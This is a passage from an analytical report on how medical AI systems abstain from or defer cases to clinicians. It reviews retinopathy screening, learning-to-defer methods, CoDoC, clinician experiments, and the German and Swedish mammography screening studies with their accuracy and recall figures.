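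The researchers changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the unreadable images along with the patients' medical records before deciding whether a visit was necessary. This spared some patients a trip, but it used specialists' time and probably brought back some of the delay that the software was meant to remove.

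How much a specialist's review helps depends on why the images failed. In the German hospital, ophthalmologists could read only about 40 of the 228 sets of images that IDx-DR had rejected, so most of those patients would still have needed an examination. A specialist might be able to read more of the Thai images if the main problem was a strict threshold, but fewer if the rooms were too dark. Better lighting would help in either case and would require nothing from the patient.

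*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) later reported the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional retina specialists who checked every image as a precaution. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The software was therefore at least as good as the specialists at reading the photographs.

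In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred for retinopathy, macular edema, poor eyesight or unreadable images, so the figure does not show how many had to travel because of a bad photograph. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) argued that the main practical advantages, such as patients being more likely to follow a referral they receive on the spot, were still unproven. They also pointed out that specialist care might not be available. Google has continued with the system and says it has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

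### Whether patients reach a specialist

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a later randomized trial, ACCESS, that tested whether an immediate result helps. The trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a Johns Hopkins diabetes center in Baltimore. One group had an IDx-DR exam during the visit. The other received a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, with an explanation of why the exam mattered and how to arrange it.

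All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The AI group's result was close to guaranteed, because staff did the AI exam on the day of enrollment. Same-day screening is still a benefit, since finding time for another appointment and getting to it are common obstacles, but the high completion rate is weak evidence of the software's quality.

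IDx-DR flagged 25 patients, of whom 16 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf's team compares this with 22% in the referral group. The comparison favors the AI because the flagged patients had just heard they probably had an eye disease, while the referral group had only heard they were due for a routine check. Among all patients, flagged or not, 20% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group saw a specialist.

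The software helped mainly by changing which patients saw a specialist. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI group's images estimated the system's specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which implies that ten of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. If those ten attended at the same rate as the others, about six saw a specialist. None of the 18 referral patients who saw a specialist had the disease. If it was equally common in both groups, about ten people in the referral group had it and went undiagnosed.

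ACCESS provides no evidence about what happens after an abstention, because IDx-DR read every patient's images without pupil-dilating drops. This would be expected in patients this young, given how strongly age affected the German results. The trial also used the system outside its approved population, since it is not authorized for people under 22.

A trial in Rwanda compared immediate and delayed results more fairly, because every patient in it had already met the criteria for referral. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they heard the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they received the advice later, after a person had graded the images. The p-value was 0.048, so the evidence for a difference is not strong. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic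 retinal assessment* reports that in a US program using IDx-DR, 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) had a follow-up appointment within three months, compared with 14 of 117 (12%) in the comparison group. The patients were not randomized, so other differences between the groups could explain part of that gap.

Attendance at these levels matters more than how the pivotal trial counted its unreadable images. If the system refers 183 of 208 people with the disease and 51.5% of them attend, about 94 reach a specialist, or 45%. Counting the ten patients with unreadable images differently changes sensitivity by less than five percentage points. But in a clinic where a fifth or a third of patients get no result, abstentions could account for a large share of the people who never reach a specialist.

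Those people may also be less likely to attend than the patients in Rwanda. Someone told only that the photograph failed has no diagnosis to worry about and may blame the camera. A clinic can at least explain that unreadable images are often a sign of eye disease, and follow up with the patient. In a pilot in northern India, described in *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, staff advised patients with unreadable images to visit the district hospital and telephoned them a month later to ask whether they had gone and what the doctors had found.

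## Learning when to defer, and how clinicians respond

Retinal screening systems reject poor-quality photographs without estimating whether a specialist would do any better with them. Learning to defer is a family of methods that pair the diagnostic model with a second rule, which estimates for each case whether the model or the clinician is more likely to be right.

These methods learn from clinicians' past decisions, so they depend on clinicians deciding the same way after the software defers a case to them. At least two experiments have tested that assumption, with different results.

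### Comparing the model with the clinician

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method. In their system, a model either answers or passes the case to a decision-maker, who may have information that the model lacks, such as the results of further tests. The designers can train the model but cannot change the decision-maker. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

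total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × *M* + *s* × *D*]

Here *s* is 0 if the model answers and 1 if it defers, *M* is the loss from the model's answer, and *D* is the loss from the clinician's decision. Only the loss from the answer or decision used in each case counts. Designers who want to limit clinicians' workload can add a fixed penalty for each deferral.

The usual version of Chow's rule replaces *D* with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the clinician's loss is the same on every case. They differ when clinicians are good at some cases and bad at others. The paper gives the example of a model that often fails to recognize melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would send possible cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

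Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right for patient A and a 90% chance for patient B. Clinicians are right for 50% of patients like A and 97% of patients like B. A rule that refers every case below 80% confidence would send A to the clinician and let the model answer for B, with an average accuracy of 70%. Learning to defer would let the model answer for A and send B to the clinician, with an average accuracy of 78.5%.

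To train such a system, designers need records of what clinicians decided on many cases. They also need a way to minimize the total number of mistakes. This is difficult because standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's settings, and a count of mistakes changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a smooth substitute for this count that can be used to train a classifier together with a "rejector", the part that decides when to defer. They proved that the substitute is consistent, which means roughly that minimizing it with enough data leads to the best possible combination of model and expert.

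That guarantee assumes that training can consider every possible rule, but a real model can represent only some of them. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the substitutes in this research also do not guarantee that training will find an error-free rule whenever the model can represent one. Later researchers have filled some of these gaps and extended the method to choose among several experts, which is closer to how a hospital works.

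### How CoDoC decides who reads a scan

Training the model and the deferral rule together is rarely possible in medicine, because hospitals buy diagnostic software that they cannot modify. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; later version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), an add-on that leaves the diagnostic software unchanged. Most of CoDoC's developers worked at Google or DeepMind.

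CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the diagnostic software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease, as determined by a biopsy, for example. It does not use the medical image. A few hundred cases are typically enough to train it, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

The diagnostic software reports disease when a score is above its own cut-off. Sending a case below the cut-off to a clinician may catch a cancer that the software would have missed, but it may also add a false alarm. If the score is above the cut-off, a clinician may prevent a false alarm or dismiss a real cancer. CoDoC estimates these gains and losses at every score, using a weight that sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. It combines them into an "advantage function" and defers at the scores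 where this function favours the clinician.

The following invented example divides 10,000 past mammograms, 100 of them with cancer, into three bands. As in the earlier example of Chow's rule, each missed cancer has a penalty of 50 and each false alarm a penalty of 1.

| AI score | Cases (cancers) | AI alone: missed, false alarms, penalty | Clinicians alone: missed, false alarms, penalty | Who decides |
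|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 8,000 (5) | 5, 0, 250 | 3, 200, 350 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1,900 (35) | 15, 500, 1,250 | 9, 250, 700 | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 100 (60) | 0, 40, 40 | 8, 15, 415 | AI |

The AI alone would have a total penalty of 1,540, and clinicians alone 1,465. Assigning each band to whichever has the lower penalty reduces the total to 990, with 14 missed cancers instead of 20, and clinicians read only 19% of the mammograms. In the lowest band, clinicians find two more cancers than the AI, but their 200 false alarms outweigh that benefit at the chosen penalties. If a missed cancer had a penalty of more than 100, that band would go to the clinicians too.

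CoDoC has to find the edges of the bands itself. A simpler method, which a German team used for mammography, tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best. With few past cases, many pairs fit equally well, and some will work badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths the data first, so a few unusual cases don't determine where a band ends. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large training sets, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

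### Results on past mammograms and chest X-rays

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Of these women, 414 had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the British programme, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. In the simulation, CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or sent the case to these readers.

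| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In its best-known result, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the readers, without missing more cancers, and reduced their workload by 66%. The specificities in the 2022 manuscript imply a smaller reduction in false positives, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer, or about a fifth. The number of readings per mammogram fell from 2.1 to 0.7. To save that much work, a screening programme would have to let software make the final decision on roughly two thirds of mammograms, with no radiologist looking at them.

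When CoDoC deferred to one reader instead of two, it could operate with only 0.15 readings per mammogram. At that setting, specificity was 96.5%, but sensitivity was 64.4%, about three percentage points below that of the two-reader process.

In a US dataset with different diagnostic software, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figure is imprecise. The first AI was less accurate in another US population that was absent from its training data. After training on local cases, CoDoC still outperformed both that AI and the radiologists, but it deferred to the radiologists in about 45% of cases.

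The tuberculosis results tell us more about when deferral can help. At three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis. The researchers simulated using the X-rays to decide who needed the laboratory test, and tried CoDoC with each of five commercial AI systems. For three systems, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the AI alone, at a similar sensitivity. The other two systems did not benefit.

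To find out why, the team gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and letting it defer in up to ten score bands. Even then, it could hardly improve on those two systems. They were much more accurate than the radiologists, whose specificity was 62.4% compared with 67.9% and 69.1% for the two systems, at slightly lower sensitivity. Sending cases to a radiologist would not have helped much in any score band. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

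The check applies only to rules based solely on the AI's score. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still identify cases where radiologists do better. Two scans can have the same score for different reasons, and a radiologist might find only one of them easy.

These were all simulations on past records. In July 2023, Dvijotham and Cemgil called the research "purely theoretical" and said it had not taken place in real clinical settings. The team released the code and planned further evaluation with outside partners.

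The simulations also assume that a radiologist reading a mammogram deferred by CoDoC would make the same decision as the original radiologist did in ordinary work. But the radiologist would know that software had already removed the easy cases, and cancer would be more common among the rest. In the invented example above, it rises from 1% of all cases to 1.8% of the deferred ones. Radiologists might therefore concentrate harder or recall more women. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume clinicians and the AI interpret cases independently, and call for prospective research in settings where they do not.

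### Clinicians who are told that the model abstains

The Michigan experiment on selective prediction, introduced at the start of this report, tested the assumption directly. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, about three quarters of them physicians and the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine online cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, rated the same three possible causes as in the team's 2023 experiment, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

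An AI model made 135 predictions, one for each condition in each of 45 patients, and 75% of them were right. The researchers selected 28 predictions on which the model was only 10% accurate, and treated these as the ones that a good abstention rule would withhold. Using this idealized rule instead of building a real one let them study how clinicians react to abstention without also testing how well software can detect its own mistakes.

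All participants began with three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 wrong predictions, but still saw the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions. Before starting, this group had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the tool had predicted the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

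The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions covered by the 28 bad predictions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from working without AI.

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53%* | 58% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
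| Conditions missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 38% | 53%* | 40% |

Withholding bad predictions avoided most of the harm to diagnostic accuracy. The 64% accuracy with bad predictions withheld was not significantly different from the 66% without AI, although the confidence intervals (54% to 73% and 56% to 75%) are too wide to show that the two are equal. The researchers tested each group only against the no-AI baseline, so they do not report whether 64% was significantly better than the 56% with bad predictions shown.

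Abstention did not bring missed diagnoses back down. When the AI abstained, clinicians missed 46% of the conditions present, compared with 39% without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, which was statistically significant. The evidence that an announced abstention makes clinicians miss more therefore comes mainly from their treatment decisions.

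Clinicians seem to have become more reluctant to diagnose a condition, since they missed more real cases but made fewer false diagnoses. About half of the conditions in this subset were present, so at the observed rates, 100 such judgments would include between three and four more missed diagnoses and three fewer false ones. Overall accuracy would hardly change, but patients would be worse off if a missed diagnosis does more harm than a false one. Treatment decisions had no such offsetting improvement, because unnecessary treatment stayed about as common as without AI.

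These results cover only the conditions on which the model abstained. On the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate, clinicians who saw the abstaining system were right 86% of the time, compared with 80% without AI and 85% when they saw every prediction. Missed diagnoses in this group also fell from 27% without AI to 20% with the abstaining system, though the difference was not significant. Weighted by the size of the two groups, overall diagnostic accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the abstaining system. A hospital with an abstention rule this good might therefore do better with the system than without it, even if patients whose conditions fall in the withheld group do slightly worse.

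### Why clinicians might miss more

Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had just confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to conditions with a visible prediction, because those came to mind more easily. Finally, a clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure.

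The third explanation is that abstention made cases feel harder. On a four-point scale, clinicians rated the cases' difficulty at 1.17 on average without AI and 1.27 when the model abstained. The researchers cite work suggesting that doctors make more diagnostic errors when they switch from quick intuition to slow analysis. But this would lead to more errors of every kind, whereas false diagnoses became slightly less common. The first two explanations fit the results better because both predict that clinicians will overlook the withheld condition in particular.

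Withholding all of a patient's predictions at once could separate the two explanations. No other condition would then stand out, so any remaining rise in missed diagnoses would suggest that clinicians were misreading the message. Changing the message might also help, for example by telling clinicians that the condition is still possible and that they should check for it.

The survey has several limitations. No patient depended on the answers, and participants typically spent about 20 minutes on all nine cases. They had only a short introduction to the tool, and the researchers think formal training might have reduced the problem. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences. A real abstention rule would also let through more wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones than the hand-picked rule did, so the benefits in this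 study are probably close to the best that abstention could achieve with this model.

Less experienced staff may gain more from abstention. Among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy from 72% to 51%, and withholding them raised it to 66%. Among physicians, accuracy was 65% without AI, 59% with wrong predictions and 63% with abstention. The study was too small to test whether the two groups really differed.

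### Messages that say more

In an earlier experiment, telling people that the model had abstained helped. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether wildlife photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Two of the researchers, Dvijotham and Cemgil, later worked on CoDoC. The model was originally meant to save volunteers from sorting through thousands of empty photographs. By deferring on 1% of images, it could reduce about 300 hours of monthly work to three.

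Each participant judged 80 photographs on which the model had deferred. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right about half of them. For each photograph, participants saw a message that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they knew only that the model had deferred, a statistically significant improvement. The researchers think participants expected a hard photograph and looked more carefully. Across all the photographs, showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

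The predictions did more harm than good because the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs that people found difficult. Most participants would have answered correctly anyway when the model was right, so showing them only its prediction improved accuracy by just 5.1 percentage points. When the model was wrong, participants were less sure of themselves and easier to mislead, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points.

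Several differences between the two experiments could explain why the same kind of message helped in one and changed the pattern of mistakes in the other. Bondi's participants were not experts, and each photograph required a single yes-or-no answer, with no other predictions to distract them. CoDoC resembles this design more than the Michigan one, because it hands a whole scan over to the clinician. But finding a hidden zebra in a photograph mainly requires careful looking, while diagnosing breathlessness also requires weighing several possible diseases. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks and levels of expertise.

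Another approach gives the clinician reasons along with the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this guided deferral. They trained a language model to read reports of spinal MRI scans and identify three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine. For each possible finding, the model writes the main reason for it, the main reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

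A small classifier also estimates the probability from the language model's internal activity. This estimate was much better calibrated than the probability the model wrote in its answer (an average error of 0.01 compared with 0.27), so the researchers used it to choose which cases to defer. The system first defers the cases with estimates closest to 50%. In one example, the model gave a probability of 60% and explained that the report described a narrowed opening pressing on a nerve but never named the condition.

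In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain findings, about 5% of the test set. They answered first. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right, which suggests they were not simply deferring to it.

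This looks like the opposite of Bondi's result, in which showing the model's prediction did harm. One possible reason is that participants could check the guidance against the report. They could verify in seconds that a report mentions nerve compression, whereas a bare prediction that a photograph contains an animal gives the viewer nothing to check. Answering first may also have protected them, although Everett's trial found no measurable benefit from doing so in diagnosis.

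The pilot cannot establish which part of the design helped. All participants received the same treatment and saw guidance only after learning that the model disagreed with them, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the report. The pilot also included no practising clinicians and used reports from a single source. A stronger test would randomly assign clinicians to receive deferred cases with no message, with a plain statement that the model had abstained, or with reasons on both sides.

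### Whether withholding predictions is fair to patients

A system that abstains more often for one group of patients gives that group less of any benefit from the model, but it can also protect the group if the model performs badly on it. Madras and colleagues pointed out that the effect depends on who takes over. If doctors are more biased against a group than the model is, the model should defer less often for those patients, even if it is uncertain. In their simulations with artificially biased and inconsistent decision-makers, learning to defer could make the combined system both more accurate and fairer.

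CoDoC showed some of this behaviour without receiving any information about the patients. The mammography AI had significantly lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of their cases. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but CoDoC still did not outperform the reader for these women.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied fairness in emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One model predicted at triage which patients would soon need intensive care or die. Another predicted at discharge which patients would return within 30 days. A separate "auditor" model then hid the predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain.

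The clinicians in this study were simulated. The researchers took the original triage scores and discharge decisions from hospital records, then changed some of them using two rules based on earlier research. Simulated clinicians always accepted the AI's warning for patients who were older, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of warnings for everyone else. They ignored any prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought.

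The researchers tried three auditors. The table gives the area under the curve, with the best of the three in the last column.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
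| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions mostly moved the results back toward those of the clinician alone. This prevented a large loss at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, but at triage, where the model was better, it lost much of the model's benefit. The combination beat both the clinician and the model only for discharges in Nashville. A hospital therefore needs to know which of the two is more accurate at a task before it starts hiding predictions.

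Brown and colleagues measured fairness by comparing groups defined by race, age and sex on how often the system correctly flagged patients who had a bad outcome and how often it wrongly flagged the others. When the model was more accurate than the clinician, hiding some of its predictions improved on the clinician's accuracy and left fairness the same or better. When the clinician was more accurate, the clinician alone was fairer or not significantly different. With the realistic models, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. The researchers had worried that an auditor might deprive some groups of the model's help, but saw no sign of this.

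The simulation assumes that clinicians who do not see a prediction act as if the model did not exist. If real clinicians took the missing prediction as reassurance, as some in the Michigan study may have done, they would miss more sick patients in whichever group had its predictions hidden most often. That could make the system less fair even if the auditor were accurate. Brown's team proposes a trial that compares showing all predictions, hiding some and showing none. Such a trial could measure how clinicians' reactions, as well as the software, affect patients in each group.

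## Mammography screening that divides cases between AI and radiologists

Breast screening programmes have tried dividing cases between AI and radiologists in studies of about 600,000 women, in which the radiologists made real decisions. The three studies in this section, from Germany, Sweden and Spain, all used software that scores each mammogram for signs of cancer, but they used the scores differently.

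| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two radiologists, with a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with no AI opinion | Two radiologists, with an alert if they judge the image normal |
| Sweden | One radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| Spain | No radiologist | Two radiologists, with AI support | Two radiologists, with AI support |

In Germany, only radiologists who chose to use the software saw its tags and alerts.

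### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they work independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. Of every 1,000 women in the German study, about 118 had their case discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 were advised to have a biopsy and 6 had cancer, so roughly six in seven recalls were false alarms.

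Having a second radiologist read each mammogram adds a lot of work and finds few extra cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 additional readings.

Screening misses some cancers even when two readers check each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers at screening from 2011 to 2016. An interval cancer is a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram, while others were already visible on it. According to Lång's team, 20% to 30% showed highly suspicious signs when researchers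 re-examined the earlier images. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

The interval cancer rate is a better test of a new reading method than the number of cancers it detects, because some detected cancers would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding these cancers (overdiagnosis) raises the detection rate without helping anyone. A fall in interval cancers is much better evidence that screening found tumours that would have caused symptoms. But it takes at least two years to measure, so most studies report detection first.

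### Two thresholds with radiologists in between

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed the German design, which they called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Their software gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. It classifies scores below a lower threshold as confidently normal and scores above an upper threshold as confidently suspicious. Examinations with scores in between go to the radiologist without any indication of what the software found.

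The researchers set the thresholds using past examinations with known results. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. They chose this pair because it raised sensitivity as far as possible without reducing specificity. CoDoC's developers later compared their own method with this simple threshold search.

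They then tested the design on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. In the table, the two percentages after each setting are the sensitivity target for the lower threshold and the specificity target for the upper one.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
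| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | |
| Decision referral, main setting (97%, 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewer false alarms (95%, 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, more cancers found (99%, 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was less accurate than an average radiologist, but the combination was more accurate than either. The AI decided the cases at the extremes, where it was very accurate, and radiologists decided the cases in the middle, where the AI made most of its errors.

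These results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every normal tag and every warning. All the cancers in the data had been found at screening, so a sensitivity of 100% would only mean that the system found every cancer the two readers had found, and the test could not show whether the software finds cancers that both readers miss. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

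### What happened to the German alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports how the design worked in practice. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. At least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software for 260,739 of the women (the AI group), and neither used it for the other 201,079 (the control group).

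Radiologists who used the software saw a "normal" tag on about 59% of examinations in their worklist. They read the rest without any AI marks. If a radiologist judged an image normal but its score was above the upper threshold, the safety net displayed an alert that showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could then keep or change the assessment.

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations | Share of alerts shown |
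|---|---|---|
| Score above the upper threshold | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist judged the image normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 100% |
| Radiologist changed the assessment | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 24% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 9% |

About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, whereas prescribers accept only about one in five drug interaction alerts. The alerts were rare, at one for every 117 examinations. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Examinations with scores above the upper threshold took longer to read (a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 for those in the middle range), but there were too few of them to add much to the total workload.

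Radiologists form an opinion before they see a warning, and this order should limit the automation bias that Dratsch's team found. The software can still influence them. A radiologist can infer from a missing "normal" tag that the software did not rate the scan as clearly normal, and after judging a scan normal can take the absence of an alert as confirmation. Within a single programme, nobody has compared this order with showing the marks from the start.

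Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each image and might have flagged some of the cancers. On the other hand, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and some of those women may have had cancer. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

### Cancers in images tagged normal

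The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists therefore caught some of the software's mistakes, but only about one in 95 recalls found a cancer. The software may have missed more than 20 cancers, since this count excludes any that the radiologists also missed.

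The software also analysed the control group's images, but the viewer those radiologists had chosen did not display the results. These radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20.

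One possible reason is that the tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of only 16 seconds on tagged images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to prevent false recalls, and the same bias could lead radiologists to miss cancers. But the evidence is weak. The counts are small, different radiologists contributed to each group, and the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women with these images (1.2%, compared with 1.1%). A radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged image might also have switched to other software before submitting the report, which could have moved the cancer into the control group. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found after alerts.

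### How radiologists' habits biased the comparison

PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read all the tagged images in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Their usual software had a synchronized zoom, which Vara's lacked for part of the study, and made it easier to show annotations to colleagues at the consensus conference.

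The AI group therefore had more easy images (59.4% were classed as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group) and fewer cancers to find, which would make the software look less useful than it was. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of only 8%.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated the probability that each examination would end up in the AI group, based on which radiologists read it and whether the software classed it as normal. They then used overlap weighting, which gives the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. An examination with a 90% probability, for example, would have a weight of 0.1 if it was in the AI group and 0.9 if it was in the control group.

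After this correction, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a 17.6% increase (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A rough check supports the direction of the correction. Among images that the software did not class as normal, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group, a 25% difference.

But some bias may remain, because the "normal" tag is a crude measure of how suspicious an image is. Among untagged images, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the upper threshold, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group's untagged images may have contained more cancers to begin with. The correction for who read the images could account for some of this. When the researchers ran their analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference was only 0.8%, but the interval was −9.9% to 11.6%.

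The recall results depend even more on the correction. Before it, the recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4 in the control group. After it, the rates were almost equal, at 37.4 and 38.3 (a difference of −2.5%, interval −6.5% to 1.7%). Easier images can't explain a higher recall rate, so the most likely reason is that radiologists who recall more women also used the software more often. If so, correcting for it was right, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on how well the statistical model separated the software's effect from the radiologists' habits.

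### One reader or two in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI system, Transpara from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

Radiologists knew the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the image first without marks and then with marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues explain that they wanted to take advantage of the bias that knowing the score would create. Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and overlook fewer tumours when they know that it is fairly common. The German designers, by contrast, had tried to keep the radiologist's first judgment as independent as possible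 in the cases that mattered most.

The trial's safety analysis, published in 2023, shows how well the score separated the 39,996 women in its AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The software gave no score for another 306 examinations, which went to standard reading. This kind of abstention is easy to manage because the hospital already had a safe procedure for these images and needed it for fewer than 1% of women.

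The researchers told radiologists to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false positive. The software flagged 490 such women. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and rejected the default for the other 301. The false-positive rate was 1.5%, the same as with standard reading.

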